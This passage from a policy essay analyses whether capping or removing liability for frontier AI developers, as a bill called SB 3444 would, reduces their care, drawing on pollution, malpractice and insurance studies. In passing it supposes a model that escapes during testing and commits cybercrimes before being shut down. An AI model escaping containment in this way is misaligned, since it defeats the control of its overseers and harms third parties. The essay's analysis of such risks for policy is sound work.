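| Negligence with a $4 billion cap | $40 million | No |
| Immunity for anything short of recklessness | Nothing | No |

The last row describes an immunity like the one in SB 3444. Under it, skipping the precaution costs the developer nothing, as long as skipping it isn't reckless. Victims could prove recklessness more easily if the developer's engineers had worked out the figures above, so such an immunity weakens the incentive to study risks as well as to reduce them.

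The effect of a limit also depends on how likely victims are to win in court. Suppose a terrorist misuses a model and the victims have only a 20 per cent chance of winning a negligence case. Even with no limit on liability, skipping a $50 million safeguard then adds only $40 million a year to the developer's expected liability. The developer would already skip the safeguard because it costs more than that, so an immunity wouldn't make it any less careful. If victims' strongest claims are indeed over careless testing and security inside the laboratory, an immunity would reduce care most there.

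A company can also reduce risk by doing less of a dangerous activity, just as a driver can drive fewer miles. Even with the isolated cluster, the developer's tests cause $100 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability the developer pays for that harm, so it would abandon the tests if they were worth less than $100 million to it. Under negligence it owes nothing once it has taken reasonable care, so it might run the tests even if they were worth only $60 million. Because negligence law already does little to discourage excessive activity, the main effect of limiting negligence claims would be to reduce care.

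### Pollution after companies gained protection

The best evidence that companies respond to expected payments comes from American factories. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened after *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about who pays to clean up toxic sites. Federal law makes the polluter pay, and a major clean-up costs $43 million on average. Before 1998, if the polluter was a subsidiary that couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts charged the parent company if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it merely could have. After *Bestfoods*, the parent had to pay only if it had operated the polluting site itself or had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud.

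The decision changed the law only in some regions, because courts in the others had already protected parent companies. Akey and Appel could therefore compare plants in the two groups, which were about equal in size, using data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that released the same chemicals, so differences between companies or industries should not explain the results.

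In the five years after the decision, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 per cent relative to plants elsewhere. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the decision, showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is a less likely explanation.

Production and employment hardly changed, but plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to report pollution-reducing changes to their production process, such as modified equipment. They did not cut back on improvements in operating practice, such as better record keeping. As the model predicts, companies produced about as much as before but took less care.

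*Bestfoods* also worked somewhat like a liability cap. A subsidiary still had to pay for a clean-up out of its own assets, and the decision protected the parent only from costs above that. Pollution rose most at the less solvent subsidiaries, where clean-up costs were most likely to exceed the subsidiary's assets. It rose even though separate federal rules on waste disposal still applied to working plants, so regulation did not fully make up for the weaker liability.

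The study has some weaknesses. It relies on factories' own emissions reports, although the Environmental Protection Agency can penalise false reports, and one of its audits found that companies' estimates were within 3 per cent of its surveyors' in most industries. Nearly 85 per cent of the observations involved no ground pollution. The effect was also modest, and it concerned routine releases of waste, not accidents.

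Akey and Appel cite earlier research that links strict liability to fewer environmental accidents. They also cite Shapira and Zingales, who argue that liability for pollution can fail to deter companies even when they are well aware of it.

### Hospitals and roads

Researchers have studied liability limits most thoroughly in medicine. Many American states cap what patients can recover for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, but not what they can recover for medical bills and lost earnings. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps.

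The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom described an early version of Zabinski and Black's study in a 2015 review for Jotwell. The study compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that did not. A broad range of avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the five states. The rise was gradual, and deaths did not increase. The published version, finished seven years later, also reports a rise in certain non-fatal injuries.

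Zabinski and Black measured safety using hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. They also conceded that some other change in health care or its regulation might have made hospitals in those five states less safe. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may also take on riskier operations, so injuries could rise without anyone becoming careless.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied doctors who are completely protected from malpractice suits by some of their patients. Soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their family members can, and everyone can sue a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on its bases, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber used these closures to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between hospitals.

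"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" reports "suggestive evidence" that immunity lowered spending on inpatient care by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. This supports part of the argument against liability limits, because doctors spent less on treatment when patients couldn't sue, as the model predicts. But it undermines another part, because the treatment they cut seems to have prevented little harm. Doctors call such treatment defensive medicine, meaning tests and procedures whose main purpose is to avoid a lawsuit.

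Other medical studies tend to support Frakes and Gruber. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between the threat of lawsuits and the quality of care. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link and five found limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results were more evenly split in obstetrics and for measures such as patient safety indicators. Seven of 16 obstetric studies found limited evidence that liability made a difference, and five of the 12 studies of those other measures found an association in at least some analyses.

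Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a larger and newer review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* They considered more than 100 results and concluded that caps on pain and suffering damages reduce the use of health care without generally making patients worse off. The exceptions, besides Zabinski and Black, include one study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps and another that found more complications in childbirth. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from damage caps, though Courtemanche and Garuccio include the unfavourable results.

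They also warn that a study can fail to find an effect because there is none or because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. It is hard to tell which, and their conclusion that caps don't generally hurt patients depends partly on studies that may have missed harm.

No-fault car insurance provides another test. Under this system, people hurt in a crash claim from an insurer regardless of who caused it, and they lose some or all of their right to sue the other driver. If liability makes people drive more carefully, crashes should increase when a government adopts no-fault insurance. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which had pure no-fault systems. Others, using more sophisticated statistics, found no effect in American states. Researchers have done nearly a dozen studies, and she considers the question unsettled.

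The disagreement may be partly about what the laws did, since most American no-fault states still let badly injured people sue. Drivers also have a reason to be careful even if nobody can sue them, because they could die in a crash.

### Why the medical results conflict

The medical studies don't all measure the same harm. Zabinski and Black found an increase in injuries but not in deaths, so a study that counted only deaths would have missed it. A study that ended soon after a cap took effect could also have missed it, because injuries increased gradually.

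Damage caps may also change a doctor's finances too little to produce a clear result. According to Engstrom, only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six good claims brings no payment. Insurance usually covers the rest, and a doctor's premium typically doesn't rise after a claim. In the model, L was already close to zero for an individual doctor, so a cap can't lower it much further. As Engstrom points out, this makes the increase that Zabinski and Black found rather surprising. Perhaps doctors respond to how likely they think a lawsuit is, which may have little to do with the actual odds.

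Caps on malpractice damages may reduce payments less than legislators intended. Sharkey (2005), in *Unintended Consequences of Medical Malpractice Damages Caps*, argued that when a state caps damages for pain and suffering, lawyers pursue other kinds of damages more vigorously. A hospital could then pay nearly as much as before.

Liability may make doctors check a diagnosis twice, but it can also lead them to order useless tests, refuse risky patients or hide mistakes. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that caps increased the number of doctors in some places, which could help patients even if each doctor became slightly less careful. An average effect near zero might therefore include a loss of care offset by gains elsewhere.

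The standard of care the law sets for doctors may affect treatment more than how much they have to pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found evidence that treatment may improve when states hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. They found no sign that treatment gets worse after states cap damages or adopt reforms that arguably tolerate lower standards. These findings would be consistent with doctors learning from the law what good practice is and then keeping to it. If AI developers behave similarly, an immunity could do harm by stopping courts from saying what reasonable care requires, regardless of its effect on expected payments.

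Michael Frakes is an author of the military study, the study of clinical standards and the 2020 review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be. Still, the 2026 review, which he did not help write, reaches much the same view.

### How far the evidence applies to catastrophes

An AI developer is more like the parent companies in Akey and Appel's study than like a doctor. It is a corporation deciding how much to invest in safety, and many of its potential victims are strangers. The limits that matter to it would apply to very large losses. Trout adds that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, so developers would lack the coverage that makes doctors less sensitive to liability. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in this gap, but the observation is relevant to liability whether or not insurers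 fill the gap.

The proposed AI limits are much stronger than most medical malpractice caps. Those caps still let patients claim for their medical bills and lost income, and lawyers can shift their efforts to those claims. A cap on a developer's total liability for one accident would prevent that shift, and SB 3444 would have barred negligence claims for the harms it covered. A weak response to malpractice caps therefore doesn't show that AI companies would respond weakly to these limits.

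Other differences make the evidence less useful to opponents of limits. Factories pollute every year, and managers can see roughly how much waste they put in the ground. A developer facing a 1 per cent annual risk would probably go decades without an accident, whether or not it had taken the precaution. Its managers would get almost no feedback, and nobody could tell them with confidence that the risk was 1 per cent rather than 0.1 or 10 per cent.

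Managers may also dismiss the danger. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions he expects in a young industry with many venture-backed companies. If managers believe that the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, they will expect the isolated cluster to save them very little, and full liability for $20 billion won't persuade them to build it. A limit would then reduce care very little, because liability was prompting hardly any.

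Accident records are unlikely to show whether liability limits reduce care. If each of the five developers that SB 3444 would probably have covered had a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, together they would average one every 20 years. Halving that risk would make it one every 40 years, and decades of data could not reliably distinguish the two rates. Researchers could learn more by measuring precautions directly, as Akey and Appel did with pollution controls. They could, for example, compare what developers spend on security before and after a change in the law.

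There is fairly good evidence that corporations take somewhat less care when the law protects them from large payments. Any estimate of the size of this effect for catastrophic AI risk is a guess. The 5 to 9 per cent from the pollution study should not be applied here, because a small percentage change in routine waste has no clear equivalent in a developer's decision whether to build a secure laboratory.

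### Whether other pressures already secure enough care

Supporters of limits can accept all this and reply that developers have many other reasons to avoid a catastrophe. It could ruin their reputation, drive away investors and send executives to prison, and most people don't want to cause mass death.

The model can include such pressures by adding R, the developer's own loss from an accident, for example from lost customers and a lower share price. The developer then minimises x + p(x)(L + R), and R can keep it careful even if L is zero. In the example, a developer with complete immunity would still build the $50 million cluster if an accident would cost it at least $10 billion in other ways, which is 2 per cent of the value of a $500 billion company. Under negligence with a $4 billion cap, an R of $2 billion would be enough.

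This is a good objection to the claim that developers would take no care without liability, but it doesn't show that they would take enough. If the cluster cost $90 million, it would still be worth building, since it prevents $100 million of expected harm. Ordinary negligence law would give a developer enough reason to build it even with nothing else at stake. A developer with immunity would need to have $18 billion of its own at stake.

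Supporters could also argue that liability on top of a large reputational loss produces too much care, which is possible under strict liability. A developer with $10 billion of its own at risk would pay up to $150 million for a precaution that prevents $100 million of harm to others. Some of that $10 billion might just be business that moves to a rival. The problem is smaller under negligence, as long as courts don't demand precautions that cost more than they are worth.

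The size of R depends on who gets hurt. Trout separates product accidents, which injure a company's customers, from accidents that injure third parties. He cites the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that market forces can partly or wholly replace liability for product accidents. If an AI coding agent brings down a customer's systems, that customer can cancel its contract and others will hear about it. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the company loses money by neglecting safety. This market pressure works less well when buyers can't judge a product's safety, which is often true of AI models.

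People who buy nothing from the developer have no such influence. Trout's example is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims have no contract to cancel, and the developer's customers may be quite satisfied with the models they use. Some customers would leave out of disgust or fear that the same thing could happen to them, but nothing would make the lost business proportionate to the $20 billion that other people lost.

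A disaster comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could also damage competitors' reputations by turning the public against AI companies in general. Each developer then has too little reason to prevent one, because rivals would bear part of the damage. Trout argues that competition can make this worse if safety research requires large spending in advance, benefits rivals who did not pay for it, or earns less than spending on better products. He acknowledges that there is little evidence on how competition affects the care companies take to avoid harming third parties, and that the studies disagree.

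Investors are a weak substitute for liability because much of their concern about accidents comes from liability. Akey and Appel found that around the oral arguments in *Bestfoods*, shares in the companies that stood to gain most did about 1 per cent better than others. Investors apparently welcomed the protection, though share prices did not react to the decision itself. Pollution later rose by about 17 per cent at plants owned by publicly traded companies, well above the average increase. The rise was concentrated in companies whose executive pay rewarded a more volatile share price. Investors may still care about a catastrophe, but these findings suggest that they worry less about harm to outsiders when the company doesn't have to pay for it.

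Conscience is harder to assess. It may explain some of the medical results, since doctors learn to do no harm and meet the people they might injure. Staff at AI developers may also care a great deal about safety, and a large enough disaster could kill them too. But a conscientious manager still has to decide whether to spend $50 million on an isolated cluster or on training a better model, and he may choose the model if he believes it will save lives. Liability puts a price on the risk to strangers, and the manager has to consider that price even if he is confident in his good intentions.

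Criminal law gives executives a personal reason to avoid the worst conduct, because a company can't serve a prison sentence for them. But prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and serious charges usually require intent or recklessness. If the developer in the worm case was only negligent, it would probably face no charges, and an immunity with an exception for recklessness would also protect it from its victims' lawsuits.

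## Whether liability can deter a harm larger than the company

The accident model assumes that a developer can pay whatever a court orders. Real companies can't lose more than they have, so liability for the largest harms is already limited in practice. Supporters of a statutory cap can therefore argue that it would change little. If an accident does $20 billion of harm and the developer goes bankrupt at $8 billion, a cap above $8 billion wouldn't reduce what victims receive or change the developer's incentives.

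### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if the damages a court could award exceed its assets and insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care a company takes. A company whose assets A are smaller than the harm treats its liability as a penalty of A. It therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, and ignores the harm above A.

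The $20 billion accident described earlier has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and the isolated computing cluster halves that chance at a cost of $50 million a year. Under strict liability, a developer with $8 billion in assets and no insurance would expect to pay $80 million a year without the cluster and $40 million with it. Because the cluster would save the developer only $40 million a year, it would skip a precaution that would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year.

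Under negligence, a developer with the cluster has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Without it, the developer faces expected payments of $80 million a year, so it spends the $50 million on the cluster. Shavell found more generally that inability to pay weakens incentives for care less under negligence than under strict liability.

A developer's assets therefore have the same effect as a liability cap. The table shows how much not buying the cluster would cost each of three developers per year under a negligence rule, and whether each would buy it.

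| Developer's assets | No legal limit | $10 billion cap | $4 billion cap | Immunity for negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $30 million, doesn't buy | $30 million, doesn't buy | $30 million, doesn't buy | Nothing, doesn't buy |
| $8 billion | $80 million, buys | $80 million, buys | $40 million, doesn't buy | Nothing, doesn't buy |
| $100 billion | $200 million, buys | $100 million, buys | $40 million, doesn't buy | Nothing, doesn't buy |

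None of the limits changes the poorest developer's decision, and the $10 billion cap makes no difference to the developer with $8 billion. Under either the $4 billion cap or the immunity, the two richer developers would no longer buy the cluster. Under the $10 billion cap, the richest developer would no longer buy a precaution that cost $150 million and met the standard of reasonable care.

Judgment-proof companies also take on too much dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, under strict liability, the developer with $8 billion would run its tests without the cluster if they were worth $90 million a year to it. The tests would cause an average of $200 million of harm a year, but the developer would expect to pay only $80 million of that.

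Shavell assumed for simplicity that care takes effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* drops that assumption and finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. A company bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, which makes those precautions cheaper in effect. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. In the example it is about $250,000 a year, because there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that the $50 million would have gone to victims.

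### Which developers could pay

In 2025, Trout examined whether frontier developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, which he considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Small start-ups such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, and Imbue, worth about $1 billion, plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money, but investors might also pull out.

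The figures for those two companies are already out of date. Trout used valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and $60 billion for Anthropic, and annualised revenue of about $2 billion for Anthropic. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A month earlier Reuters had cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A $20 billion judgment would hurt either company but probably wouldn't be enough to bankrupt it.

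A high valuation doesn't mean that victims could collect that much. Much of a start-up's value lies in expected profits, software and staff. Staff can leave, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a rival. A catastrophe would also lower the valuation just when the company needed to raise money. Trout regards xAI as safer than most start-ups, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backs it. But shareholders aren't ordinarily liable for a company's debts, so victims would benefit from Musk's fortune only if he chose to put more of it into the company.

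Deterrence depends on what a company's owners could lose, which can be more than victims could collect. Trout cites the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. A developer with $8 billion in assets might be worth $60 billion as a going concern. If it owed $20 billion in damages, its owners would rather raise the money than lose the company, so it has reason to take as much care as if it had the assets to pay in full.

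The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. Evans and Gilpatric find that a company takes less care when it is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident. A start-up that expects to fail if a rival releases a better model first has little reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that will probably never happen.

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason frontier developers take too little care. His intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. This is only an intuition, though he admits the conclusion surprised him and goes against his own earlier work. The newer valuations make his conclusion more plausible for the largest start-ups.

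Some harms would exceed the wealth of any developer. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen that killed a million people, and each death led to a claim of $5 million, the claims would total $5 trillion. Liability could still influence a rich company. Under strict liability, a company that could pay $1 trillion would reduce its expected liability by $5 billion a year if it halved a 1 per cent annual risk of that disaster. That saving is a fifth of the $25 billion of expected harm prevented, so the company would spend too little on reducing the risk. But with a $20 billion cap, it would save only $100 million a year. A cap can therefore remove nearly all of the incentive that liability gives a developer, even when the harm far exceeds what the developer could pay.

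Liability cannot deter a disaster that would leave no working courts or nobody to sue, because the developer expects to pay nothing afterwards, whether or not a statute limits what it owes. Tran makes the weaker claim that some catastrophes could exceed any single state's capacity to provide a remedy. Trout answers that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of human extinction, to the extent the two risks are correlated. That seems plausible for careless containment, which could lead to either, but it is less reassuring about dangers that appear only in much more capable models.

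### Evidence that companies exploit their inability to pay

A company can make itself judgment-proof by moving dangerous work into a firm with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied this possibility in industries where workers fall ill years after exposure to a hazard. The delay gives companies time to restructure before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins examined the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. In a book chapter on the same subject, they link those changes to "substantial changes" in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

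This is indirect evidence, because a count of new firms doesn't show who moved work into them or why. Some individual cases are clearer. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that the company contaminated its plant and illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The company was worth $32 by the time the Environmental Protection Agency fined it $3.8 million, and it never paid the fine.

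Alberini and Austin also compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as more states adopted strict liability for polluters. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt it, so a simple comparison makes strict liability look harmful. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. They also found signs that companies passed riskier processes to smaller firms, which liability affected less, and thought this was widespread. The abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* is more cautious, stating that small firms may have specialised in riskier work but that their number had not necessarily grown in response to liability.

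An AI developer could do something similar by running dangerous tests in a thinly funded subsidiary or hiring a contractor to run them. Alphabet's wealth would then help victims only if a court held Alphabet itself liable. American law often protects parent companies from liability for their subsidiaries, and Akey and Appel found that this protection reduced care at factories.

The most useful evidence on how to correct the problem comes from Texas. Before 2001, a small oil or gas producer there could pollute groundwater, declare bankruptcy and leave others to pay for the clean-up. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines a rule that, from that year, required producers to arrange outside financial cover, such as a bond, for environmental damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Providers based their prices on each producer's finances and safety record.

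Small producers broke the state's water protection rules noticeably less often after the change. Large producers, which had always had more to lose, did not meaningfully change their behavior, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small producers cut output, and those with the worst records left the industry, so part of the improvement came from dirty firms closing rather than firms becoming cleaner. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, he calls such requirements "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries".

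Bonds work only up to the amount they guarantee, and legislatures tend to set that amount too low. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, the required bonds were less than the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 unplugged wells without a solvent owner (Insurance Journal, *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*, 2026). Companies that sell cover to oil producers can learn from thousands of wells and decades of violations, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophic AI accidents.

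### Charging for the catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He argues that courts should award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a risk too large to insure, even if the developer was neither malicious nor reckless. The damages would reflect the disaster that might have happened.

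Suppose a developer's tests have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer could never pay for the disaster. Suppose that every two years, on average, one of its models also escapes from a test and does $100 million of damage before engineers shut it down. Adding $2 billion in punitive damages to each of these accidents would make the developer pay an average of $1 billion a year, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

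The method depends on frequent warnings. If an accident that reveals the risk happens only once a century, the award has to be $100 billion, and the developer may be judgment-proof again. A disaster that comes without any smaller accident costs the developer nothing. Developers might also concentrate on preventing or hiding the visible accidents, which wouldn't necessarily make a disaster less likely.

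Courts would struggle with the calculation too, because the whole award depends on a jury's estimate of the probability of something that has never happened. They would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The $2 billion award would be 20 times the harm, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

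An immunity like SB 3444's would not have blocked Weil's method, because it left smaller accidents under ordinary law. A legislature could combine the two, but developers would then lose much of what they wanted from the immunity.

### Making developers insure

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the developer with $8 billion bought cover for the whole $20 billion, three-fifths of its premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory, and found that the result depends on whether insurers can observe how much care the company takes.

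Under strict liability, an insurer that can check whether the developer has built the cluster would charge about $200 million a year without it and $100 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. The developer saves $100 million by spending $50 million, so it builds the cluster. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same premium either way. The developer then has no reason to build anything and takes less care than it would uninsured, when its own $8 billion would be at risk.

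Insurers can check equipment more easily than conduct. In Shavell's example, an insurer can verify that a utility has installed a safety device but may not be able to judge how well the utility trains its operators. An AI insurer could inspect an isolated cluster but would have much more trouble finding out whether managers take alarming test results seriously.

Weil has suggested that the insurance should start only after the developer's own assets run out. The developer in the example would remain responsible for the first $8 billion and insure the other $12 billion. If the insurer could observe the developer's care, building the cluster would save the developer $60 million in premiums and $40 million in its own expected payments, for the full $100 million. If the insurer couldn't, the developer would still have the $40 million incentive it had before.

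Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance can also keep small companies out of the market. A careful start-up might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Requiring every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets is a cruder alternative. Shavell (1986) gives the example of a chemical plant that causes $100,000 of harm on average but could cause several million dollars' worth. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could easily pay for the average harm and might have been fairly careful.

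Trout accepts that insurance can make companies careless and asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this. Insurers can adjust premiums to the risk, make the company bear part of each loss, inspect it, demand safety measures or refuse cover. They can also pay for research, as American car insurers do by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates cars for crash protection. Trout calls such cooperation the exception, because insurers usually compete, and some underprice a risk to win customers.

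Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. With no rivals, it could keep the benefits of its safety research and wouldn't need to underprice its cover. The law would have to compel developers to join, and would bar them from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. He doesn't expect the market to produce this arrangement by itself. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single error well below the policy's total limit.

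Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much more doubtful. Their *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws its lessons from cybersecurity, where companies have bought insurance against hacking for years. Trout notes that in the 2010s some insurers were caught off guard by cyber losses that their ordinary policies turned out to cover.

Insurers may also help their customers avoid liability without making them safer. Trout reports that some encouraged box-ticking or hiding information, and cites *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022) by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods. Evidentiary privilege can keep a lawyer-directed investigation out of court. A hacked company then has a reason to put little in writing about what went wrong, and its insurer learns less about which defences work. An AI developer would have the same reason to write little down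 after an accident.

These doubts are stronger for AI catastrophes, since insurers can at least learn from a steady supply of hacking claims. Trout's single insurer would avoid some of the trouble, because it could study a handful of developers closely. He also argues that strict liability gives lawyers fewer ways to get a company out of paying. But an insurer can work closely with developers and still not know how large the annual risk is, which it needs to know to set the premium.

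### Making developers pay for one another

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that developers share the part of a loss that the responsible developer can't pay. If one of five developers caused a $20 billion accident and had only $8 billion, the other four could each owe $3 billion of the remaining $12 billion.

Victims would receive the full sum, and the other four developers would have a reason to care about their rival's safety. If the rival built the cluster under strict liability, it would save $40 million a year and the other four would save $15 million each. The total, $100 million, equals the expected harm that the cluster prevents, so the group would gain by paying for it.

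No single member would gain enough to pay the $50 million alone, so the developers would have to organise. They would need to inspect one another's laboratories, which competitors guard closely, and antitrust law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves. A careful developer might reasonably resent paying for a careless one. It might also use safety as a pretext for keeping poorer newcomers out. The shared fund can't exceed what the whole industry is worth, so it couldn't cover a $10 trillion disaster.

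### Accepting a limit in return for insurance

Trout favors making a developer's liability "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt people other than its customers. Exclusive liability means victims could sue only the developer. As a precedent, Trout has used American nuclear law, which combines private insurance with shared responsibility among operators.

The ceiling keeps the risk small enough to insure, and exclusive liability lets one policy cover the whole accident. Suppose the ceiling is $20 billion and the developer has to insure all of it. Victims of a $20 billion accident would collect in full even if the developer had only $8 billion in assets. Under ordinary law, they would have to prove negligence and could then collect at most $8 billion.

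Victims of a rich developer could be worse off under Trout's rule. If an accident caused $50 billion of harm, they would receive $20 billion, while today a negligent developer with enough money would owe them the full $50 billion. They would also lose any claim against a customer or supplier that had contributed to the accident. Whether victims would be better off overall depends on how often negligence claims would fail and how much the developer could pay.

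Insurance may not need the ceiling. An insurer limits its exposure by writing a maximum into the policy, so a legislature could require $20 billion of cover and leave the developer liable for everything above it. The better argument for a ceiling is that developers might not accept strict liability without one, which makes it a political concession. Even so, Trout's limit would give victims insurance and relief from proving fault in return, while SB 3444 offered neither.

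### What a catastrophe threshold removes

SB 3444's immunity would have begun at $1 billion of damage or 100 people killed or seriously injured. Inability to pay is a poor justification for immunity that starts so low. If a developer can pay $100 billion, liability works as intended for both a $2 billion accident and a $50 billion one, and the immunity would have removed it for both. At $5 million a victim, claims for 100 deaths would total $500 million, about three days of revenue at the rate reported for Anthropic.

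The bill would also have reduced what the victims of poorer developers could collect. Under a cap higher than the developer's assets, victims can still collect everything the developer has, but under an immunity they could not collect even the $8 billion. Few very poor companies would have met the bill's computing threshold, though.

A legislature could avoid these effects by setting the cap above the value of everything the developer owns. Such a cap would do nothing at first, but if the developer grew, it could soon protect a company able to pay more than the cap. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion in March 2025 and was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion 18 months later.

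## The argument that limits encourage innovation

Liability can also deter too much. A developer that fears an enormous judgment might keep a useful model off the market, and the people the model would have helped can't sue anyone for their loss. OpenAI touched on this when it defended SB 3444 as a way to let people and businesses have the technology. A supporter can make the case more fully:

1. A new technology benefits many people who pay its maker little or nothing.
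2. The maker faces damages that are large and hard to predict.
3. It responds partly by withholding useful products, as well as by making products safer.
4. A liability limit brings the withheld products back more cheaply than other measures would.

The first premise is standard economics. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) describes research as partly a public good. Others can use much of what a company discovers without paying for it, so companies invest less in research than society would want.

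### A useful model that loses money

Suppose a developer could release a model that helps biologists design drugs. The model would be worth $1 billion a year to everyone who benefits, including patients, but customers would pay only $200 million. Building and running it would cost $120 million a year. Even with every reasonable precaution, its accidents would cause an average of $100 million a year in harm to strangers. Society would be $780 million a year better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million a year and wouldn't release it.

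A liability cap that halved the developer's expected payments would turn the loss into a $30 million profit. Victims would bear $50 million of harm a year, and the public would get a model worth far more than that. But the cap would help a second model just as much, one that writes marketing copy and is worth only $210 million to everyone combined.

| Per year | Drug-design model | Marketing model |
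|---|---|---|
| Benefit to everyone | $1,000 million | $210 million |
| What customers pay | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cost of building and running it | $120 million | $120 million |
| Expected harm to strangers | $100 million | $100 million |
| Society's gain or loss | $780 million gain | $10 million loss |
| Developer's result under strict liability | $20 million loss | $20 million loss |
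| Developer's result with the cap | $30 million profit | $30 million profit |

The developer would release both models with the cap and neither without it. Whether a limit helps overall therefore depends on what kind of product uncapped liability keeps off the market. It also depends on competition. If a rival already sells a drug-design model that is nearly as good, biologists will use that one, and society loses much less than $780 million when the first developer withholds its own.

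These calculations assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the accidents that remain, so it would earn $80 million a year from the drug-design model and release it even without a liability cap. A frontier developer today would mostly face negligence claims. The argument for limits therefore depends heavily on the second premise, particularly the idea that careful companies end up paying anyway.

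### Why a careful company may still pay

In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist Kip Viscusi argues that courts make excessive and unpredictable awards and treat new products worse than familiar ones. He counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million by 2008, the largest being $145 billion against cigarette companies. Florida's courts later threw that award out, so the amounts first awarded overstate what companies pay, but a board deciding whether to launch a product can't rely on a court to overturn an award.

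However, the prospect of punitive damages is a weak reason for an immunity like SB 3444's, because the bill would still have allowed lawsuits against reckless developers.

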